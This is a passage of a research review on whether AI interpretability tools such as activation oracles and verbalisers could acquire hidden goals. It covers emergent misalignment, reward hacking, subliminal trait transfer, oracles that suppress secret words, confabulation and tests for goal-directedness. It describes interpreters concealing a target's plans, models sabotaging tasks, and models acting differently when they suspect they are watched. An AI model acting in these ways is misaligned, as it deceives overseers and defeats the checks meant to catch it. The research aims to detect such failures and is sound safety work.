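An activation oracle is trained on accurate answers to direct questions. The answers can mention bad conduct, such as a target deceiving its user, but they do so because the question asks about it. This is much closer to writing insecure code for a security class than to hiding flaws in code. The proportion of bad content also matters. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment, so a few unpleasant passages among an oracle's million examples are unlikely to cause it.

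Some interpretive training links honesty more closely to bad conduct. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of Llama-3.3-70B to behave in particular ways, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single set of added weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. The correct answers are confessions, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead." With this tool, an auditing agent identified hidden behaviours in 59% of attempts, versus 53% with the next-best tool. The persona account doesn't clearly predict how such training affects a model's character, because the speaker is honest but also admits to causing harm. An oracle avoids this ambiguity if it describes the target as a separate model.

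Reinforcement learning could be a problem even if nobody writes a dishonest example. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to *reward hack*, or get high scores by exploiting flaws in how training measures success. A verbaliser that learned to include false details because they help the reconstructor would be doing something similar. On the persona account, this should matter mainly if the verbaliser represents the details as false, because otherwise the habit of including them is not evidence to the network that it is dishonest.

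### Training against what a model believes

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that training on harmless subjects can cause misalignment if the model believes the training answers are false. They had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them to be even more wrong. An AI judge rated how wrong each answer was, and they fine-tuned copies of the model on five groups of answers, from mildly wrong to absurd. Among copies trained on mathematics answers, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% for the mildest group to over 60% for the most absurd. General ability was mostly unaffected.

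After this training, the models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but in multiple-choice questions they still assigned higher probabilities to the right ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. To study it more closely, they taught the model false versions of 12 facts, one at a time, and used a probe to measure how true the model's activations made each version seem:

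Surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text. If the true statements average 2, the false ones average 0.5 and *s* is 0.5, the surviving belief is 3. A value below 0 means the false version has replaced the true one. The more the model still believed the truth, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

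The method of teaching each falsehood also mattered. The training answers came either from a model told to assert the falsehood or from one given a coherent story in which it was true. The story version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 falsehoods. A standard content filter flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of data, so developers might not notice the risk beforehand.

This doesn't fully separate belief from apparent intent. Someone who gives absurd answers in a serious tone seems to be trolling, which is also evidence about character. The two ways of teaching a fact also produced differently worded answers. The experiments covered only Qwen and Gemma models fine-tuned with LoRA, though developers usually build oracles this way too.

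Interpreters seldom train on answers that they have reason to disbelieve. At the start of training, an oracle can't read activations well enough to have a firm view of what they contain. A more common problem is that the activation doesn't contain the correct answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that the older set of questions about system prompts may reward guessing in such cases. A guess made without evidence is different from a statement the model thinks is false, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test guesses.

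The risk is greater late in a verbaliser's training, when it can read activations well but still gets higher rewards for some false details. Researchers could use a probe to check whether the verbaliser internally distinguishes these details from true ones. They could also test an even better case that already exists, the verbalisers that learned to write entirely implausible descriptions and kept doing so through reinforcement learning. If training interpreters to write things they don't believe makes them misaligned, those verbalisers should give misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

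### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire bad tendencies from data that look harmless and accurate. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a *teacher* model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, a *student* model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

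Misalignment can also pass from a teacher model to its students through seemingly harmless data. Cloud and colleagues had a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code generate number sequences, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. Students trained on the teacher's reasoning about school mathematics did so about 8% of the time, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions that an AI judge considered harmless. The rate for students of well-behaved teachers was below 1%.

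Traits passed reliably only between models that shared a starting point or had been closely matched in behaviour. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data, its weights can't move against the direction the teacher's weights moved, and they almost always move partly along it.

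A network with two weights shows how this works. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the trait is its output for the input (1, 1). The teacher and student both start with weights of (0, 0). Training changes the teacher's weights to (0.1, 0.2), which raises its trait from 0 to 0.3. The student is then trained to match the teacher only on the input (1, 0), where the teacher's output is 0.1. The student's weights become (0.1, 0), so its trait also rises, to 0.1, even though it never trained on (1, 1). But if the student had started at (0.4, 0.1), the same training would have changed its weights to (0.1, 0.1) and lowered its trait from 0.5 to 0.2.

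Many interpreters share a starting point with their target, so this condition often holds. But the student must also imitate the outputs of a model with a trait the student lacks, and most interpretive training doesn't involve that.

| Interpreter | Shares a starting point with the target? | Imitates outputs that could carry a new trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard oracle | Yes | No, its answers come from datasets and other sources |
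| Oracle trained on text by the model it was copied from | Yes | No, the two models have the same traits |
| Oracle trained on text by a later, fine-tuned version | Yes | Yes |
| Verbaliser during reinforcement learning | Usually | No, its reward comes from reconstruction |
| Tracr decompiler | No | No |

The third row matters because developers have begun to train oracles on text that the target wrote. This is safe in the respect considered here if the oracle was copied from the target itself. It is risky if the oracle was copied from an earlier version and the target has since picked up a bad trait. Filtering the text for bad content wouldn't necessarily help. Developers could instead use text from an unrelated model for context prediction and run the target on it only to collect activations.

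A model that writes training answers can also pass its traits to the model trained on them. Claude writes the example descriptions for the verbaliser's warm start, so this could happen if Claude and the verbaliser descend from the same weights.

The 2026 paper *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, the effect would be more relevant to oracles. But Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated it in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so LoRA can't be the only cause.

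The theorem doesn't cover oracles, which take in a target's activations without having to imitate them. But in one experiment, a trait seemed to pass from target to oracle. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used targets that each had a secret word, such as "moon". All the oracles started from the original model and trained on the same text, and only the source of the activations differed. In the setting with the clearest effect, the oracles were tested on targets that gave hints about their word. An oracle trained on the original model's activations named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a target with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a target with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside the oracles in the 35% group.

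The oracle might have picked up the target's habit of avoiding the word "moon". A simpler explanation is that nearly every activation during training contained a trace of the word that never helped with the answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the oracle, without any activations, what orbits the Earth. If it still avoided the word, it would have picked up the habit itself.

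### Has anyone measured the change?

No published study appears to have compared the general behaviour of an activation oracle or a verbaliser before and after interpretive training. Researchers have tested these systems mainly on how well they interpret. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on even seemingly harmless data can have side effects on alignment, and that these show up only if someone tests the finished model for them.

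The closest evidence concerns models that learn to report on their own activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) added a vector for a concept, such as London, to a model's activations and trained the model to detect and name it. Their best model, based on Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of new concepts. But with no vector added, it complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. Some models also lost ability, with Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school mathematics problems falling from 82.8% to 13.0%.

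This shows that training a model to read activations can come with serious side effects, but it isn't evidence of new motives. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to comply with harmful requests don't show the same broad misalignment as models trained on insecure code. Many kinds of fine-tuning are also known to weaken refusals, and half of the training data in *Steering Awareness* was ordinary instructions and responses, so learning to detect vectors may not have caused the weaker refusals.

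Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report milder side effects in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They trained small Llama models to work out which of ten sentences had a vector added to it. The 8-billion-weight model's score on MMLU fell from 69.6% to 67.7% or 68.6% in the versions that varied the layer, and to 61.8% in the worst version. MMLU measures knowledge, so these scores don't show whether the model's conduct changed. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report the activity of individual neurons. It says such training "likely will not impact" their alignment, but as an expectation rather than a finding.

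A direct experiment would be fairly cheap, because switching off an oracle's added weights restores the original model for comparison. Researchers would need to train at least four versions from the same model:

- a standard oracle;
- a model that trains on the same questions and answers but reads the original text instead of activations;
- an oracle that first learns to read activations, then trains on answers that contradict them;
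- an oracle that trains on harmless-looking text by a misaligned version of the model.

The second version would show how much of any change comes from ordinary fine-tuning. The third and fourth would test the effects of disbelief and subliminal learning. Every version should respond to open-ended questions and harmful requests, and carry out longer tasks that could reveal a consistent aim. Researchers would have to format some of these tests like the interpretive training, including activations, because Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when questions resembled the training data. The tests would also need many answers, because an interpreter that gave misaligned answers 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 300 independent answers.

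Interpreters trained from scratch don't face these risks in the same form. A decompiler trained only on weights and code has no reckless persona for training to bring out, and no beliefs about the world that its training answers could contradict. Subliminal learning could still occur if developers trained one decompiler to imitate another that started from the same random weights. But the student could pick up only traits the teacher had, such as a tendency to make certain decompilation mistakes.

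## What have tests of working interpreters found?

Nobody seems to have tested an interpreter directly for goals, but researchers have documented many ways interpreters go wrong. An interpreter with a goal would also give wrong answers, and any single one might look like an ordinary mistake. But the pattern should be different, because ordinary mistakes depend on what the interpreter has learned and what its input contains, while mistakes that serve a goal should also depend on the consequences of the answer.

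### Oracles that stopped naming a word

In the July 2026 study *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, oracles developed a blind spot for secret words, which is the failure that looks most like concealment. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Cooperative copies gave clues to their word without saying it, and strict copies also refused attempts to extract it. Half of each kind trained only on this game, and the other half trained on an equal mix of the game and ordinary chat.

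The oracles all started from the original Qwen3-8B rather than from a target's weights, so they could not inherit a target's habit of hiding. The table shows how often they named the secret word from activations recorded when a user asked the target for a hint. It covers the clearest case, described earlier, and two others. The base oracle was trained on the original model's activations.

| Targets under test | Base oracle | Oracles trained on a different word | Oracles trained on the same word |
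|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, game only | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Cooperative, half ordinary chat | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Strict, game only | 44% | 39% | 37% |

In the oracles with the largest gap, a probe on one of the last layers was still about 93% accurate at identifying which of the five words a target was hiding, nearly as accurate as in the base oracle. But when the researchers converted that layer's activations directly into a ranking of about 152,000 tokens, the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the base oracle and 8,788 in the leaf oracle.

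The suppression was slight in the early layers and grew sharply in the later ones. Switching off the oracle's added weights in six middle layers made the hidden word 1.5 to 3 times as likely, but switching them off in the last six did not consistently help. These tests used only 20 examples per word. The oracles' output probabilities also showed no sign of uncertainty. On hints from the leaf target, the leaf oracle gave its top answer a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the base oracle.

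An oracle that contains the answer but confidently gives another could be hiding it on purpose. If so, it should adapt to circumstances, for instance by giving the answer when it is harmless, and it should keep hiding the answer even when doing so lowers its score. If the oracle has merely learned to leave the word out, the omission should depend on what stayed constant during its training.

The gap depends on the training word. The researchers made a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon". Compared with the base oracle, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" 82% less probability and "moon" 25% less. The moon oracle gave "moon" 55% less and "leaf" slightly more. These results rule out a general inability to read such targets as the cause, but a goal of hiding one particular word would produce the same results.

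How constantly the word was present in the targets' activations is more informative. The researchers gave the targets unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic problems, and measured how fine-tuning had shifted their activations. In cooperative targets trained only on the game, four of the five words (counted with a space before them) ranked between about 350 and 3,800 in this shift, where a lower number means a stronger trace. In those also trained on ordinary chat, the same words ranked between about 21,000 and 39,000. The oracles trained on the first group, where the trace was much more constant, had a much larger gap. The fifth word, "book", doesn't fit this pattern, because its trace on unrelated prompts was weak in both groups but its gap was still large in the first.

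The results for the strict targets also suggest that the oracles did not pick up a goal from their targets. The strict targets were the most secretive, but the oracles trained on them had almost no gap. This evidence is weaker, since even the base oracle had trouble reading strict targets.

On the whole, the data support learned omission, in which the oracle learns to ignore a trace that never helps with its training answers, but this doesn't explain everything. When the researchers made the cooperative, game-only targets give a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand", the base oracle named the word 68% of the time. Oracles trained on a different word did so 4% of the time, and those trained on the same word less than 1%. Training on these targets had evidently damaged the oracles' ability to read faint traces of any hidden word.

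The study didn't test the predictions that would best show whether an oracle leaves out the hidden word because it has a goal or has only learned to omit it. The researchers always asked the same question, never varied what would follow from the answer, and didn't penalise the omission. Researchers could test this by continuing an oracle's training with a few examples in which the hidden word is the right answer. A learned omission should then fade in every setting, whereas an oracle with a goal might name the word in the format it was trained on and keep leaving it out elsewhere.

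### Answers that don't come from the activations

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. About half of the oracles' free-text answers were too vague to check, according to Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. When pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently made things up.

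Even correct answers can be misleading because of *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that. Suppose a target is given an angry email about a late refund, and the oracle answers that the target thinks the customer is upset. The oracle may have found this judgement in the activation, or recovered a few words of the email and made the judgement itself. Most of an oracle's training is context prediction, which trains it to recover text.

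*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* therefore used three tasks in which the nearby text doesn't help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all of them. When asked what answer a target was about to give to an arithmetic problem, the oracles produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. They couldn't reliably detect when a target had changed its answer to please the user, or identify what was missing from an incomplete logic puzzle. They did better at explaining why a target was about to reconsider its reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the text just before the activation.

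Poor training is enough to explain why oracles give vague answers and repeat the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem. Changes to the training data have already made their answers less vague. Vagueness would help an interpreter that wanted to avoid being caught, but repeating the same numbers has no obvious purpose.

An interpreter can also answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with invented people in the 2026 version of their study. In one dataset, each person's nationality, favourite food and other attributes were typical for someone with that name. A second dataset shuffled the attributes, and a third used made-up names and attributes. The researchers fine-tuned a separate target on each dataset, then put questions about the people to a verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations. The verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time for the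 typical people, 3% for the shuffled ones and never for the made-up ones. It seems to have guessed the country from the name.

In the reverse experiment, the verbaliser had trained on made-up people that the target had never encountered. It still gave the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbaliser would have scored zero, which is too strict because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing alone could score 10% or more. But some of the scores are well above that.

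These mistakes lean towards the interpreter's prior assumptions, so they could be hard to distinguish from the effects of a goal of protecting the target. An interpreter built from a well-behaved model might describe a misaligned target as well-behaved simply because it assumes the target is like itself. Testing it only on well-behaved targets wouldn't reveal the problem.

Interpreters sometimes get their answers from the activations they are given rather than from their own knowledge. In the secret-word game, the oracle receives only activations from a prompt that doesn't contain the word. Torrielli and colleagues point out that with 20 possible words, an oracle that ignored these activations could be right at most one time in twenty. All four oracles they tested did much better.

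### False details and empty confidence

Verbalisers confabulate, meaning they confidently describe things that aren't there. One description from the rabbit experiment quoted the line "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which did not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims that the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 made about ordinary text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training even though reconstruction improved.

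Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. This looks like informed guessing, and the errors don't seem to favour any particular outcome. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, because they had the text to compare them with. If a verbaliser were biased only when it described a target's intentions, this test would not detect the bias.

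Oracles are also bad at stating how sure they are. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion weights, on 20 secret words. They collected 6,000 answers from each oracle for each way of measuring confidence. When they asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the one for Gemma-2-9B wrote 100 almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were right. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

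Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared was a much better guide to whether an answer was right than the oracle's stated confidence. For a target hiding the word "blue", the Qwen3.6 oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. Repeating the questions gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

The best method made the oracle choose from a list of the 20 words by comparing the probability it gave to each. This raised accuracy from 22–43% in free text to 53–65%. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password", or sometimes nothing. Torrielli and colleagues explain that in free text, every plausible word takes some probability away from the correct one.

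An oracle can therefore fail, for a harmless reason, to give an answer it contains. Its exaggerated confidence doesn't suggest a goal either, because ordinary chat models also overstate their confidence, and a confidence score that is 100 whether the answer is right or wrong can't favour particular answers.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Looking for signs of a goal in mistakes that researchers happened to find is a weak test. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a formal measure that applies to any system whose decisions affect something. It scores how much better one can predict the decisions by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

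*MEG* = max E[log *P*(*d*) − log(1/*n*)]

*MEG* stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. *d* is the decision the system makes, *n* is the number of options, and *P*(*d*) is the probability of that decision according to a model of an agent with the goal. E is the average over many decisions. Since a system can pursue a goal well or badly, "max" selects the level of competence that predicts the decisions best. At each level, the model is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid adding assumptions beyond the goal.

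Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average of log *P*(*d*) is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

The measure also applies to an interpreter that labels targets "safe" or "unsafe", where developers release those it labels safe. The table compares how well two possible goals predict its labels. The lenient interpreter labels every safe target and 60% of the unsafe ones "safe".

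| Interpreter | Targets that are safe | Verdicts of "safe" | Score for "get targets released" | Score for "judge correctly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Lenient | 50% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Accurate | 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The measure identifies the lenient interpreter when half the targets are safe. But if most targets are safe, an accurate interpreter gets the same score for "get targets released", so one has to compare several possible goals. The lenient interpreter also scores 0.19 whether it has the goal of getting targets released or has only learned to say "safe" too often.

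MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The score depends on which variables are measured, so it can be misleadingly low if nobody measures the outcome a system pursues. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input counts as fully goal-directed towards its own outputs, so measuring a language model against its own text reveals little. The score is always zero for an outcome the system can't affect. An interpreter whose verdicts nobody acts on therefore scores zero for "get targets released", even if it would pursue that goal given the chance. The measure also covers only behaviour in the situations tested.

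A system may also fail at a task because it isn't able to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

*GD* = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

In one experiment, models took fewer measurements of a block's height when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. The Gemma-2-9B oracle scored 22% in free text and 59% with the list, and guessing would score 5%. If 59% is the best it can do, a rough calculation is that it uses (22 − 5) / (59 − 5), or about 31%, of its ability in free text. This figure doesn't show whether a competing goal or the answer format is responsible, but the oracle's generic wrong answers suggest it is the format.

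In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way to a square on a grid. Some grids contained a useless key, with no door to open. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The model might have had a goal of collecting keys, or the keys might just have distracted it. The researchers also used probes to read the model's planned moves and its beliefs about the grid, and they argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether a model has a goal.

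In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and its run fits all of these. Probes don't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as the goal. An interpreter's lenient verdicts could likewise fit a goal of getting targets released or of pleasing the developers. This is a serious objection to attributing one exact goal to a system, but auditors mainly need to know whether the interpreter's answers change when only the consequences do.

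### What a direct test would need

A direct test would keep the activations the same and vary only the stated consequences of the answer. Researchers would first plant a secret in the target and confirm that the interpreter could read it. They would then ask the same question several times, each time with a different note about the consequences. In one note, they might write that developers will delete the target if the interpreter reports a secret, and in another, that developers will delete it if the interpreter reports none.

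An interpreter without a goal should give the same answer whatever consequences the note describes, and so should one that has learned to be lenient. An interpreter with the goal of protecting the target would change its answer when the consequences changed. Language models often react to small changes in wording, so the researchers would also need control notes that describe trivial consequences, such as renaming a file. They should test whether any effect appears with different questions and persists after training that penalises it. Even then, an interpreter that recognised the test might behave well only during the test.

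This test suits oracles, and researchers could adapt it for verbalisers. The Tracr decompiler can't read a note, but researchers could still check whether its mistakes are consistently biased in one direction. Such a bias alone wouldn't show that the decompiler had a goal.

### Can interpreters check interpreters?

Some checks don't require a theory of goals. The simplest is to use targets whose secrets are known, as in the secret-word game and the audit of the misaligned Haiku model. Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs on which the target and the interpreter would give different answers. If the interpreter's answer changes to match the target's once it receives the activations, it is probably reading them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve.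 Donnelly and colleagues asked the oracle their "evaluation or deployment" question with the options in both orders, so that a preference for one position would cancel out.

Planted secrets are usually much simpler than real plans, however, and an interpreter with a goal might report them while hiding real ones.

Auditors can also compare interpreters that were trained differently. In the blind-spot study, the base oracle usually named words that the fine-tuned oracles left out, so an auditor using both would have noticed the disagreement. This works only to the extent that the interpreters make different mistakes. Two interpreters that each miss a hidden plan 10% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but at least 5% of the time if half of each one's misses come from a shared cause. Oracles built from the same language model with the same recipe probably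 share many causes of error.

Using simpler tools at each step can stop the regress in which every opaque checker needs its own checker. In the blind-spot study, linear probes, which are too simple to have goals of their own, showed that the oracle still contained the word. Switching off added weights showed roughly where the suppression arose. But the researchers could use probes only because they knew the five possible words, and the probes couldn't show why the oracle left the word out.

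The regress can also end with an experiment or a fact about the target that doesn't depend on any interpreter. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and Claude still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

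This approach works for any explanation that leads to a testable prediction. It is much harder to apply to the claims that matter most, such as claims about whether a model would act differently if it were sure nobody was watching. Researchers can try to create that situation, but they fail if the model suspects it is being tested.
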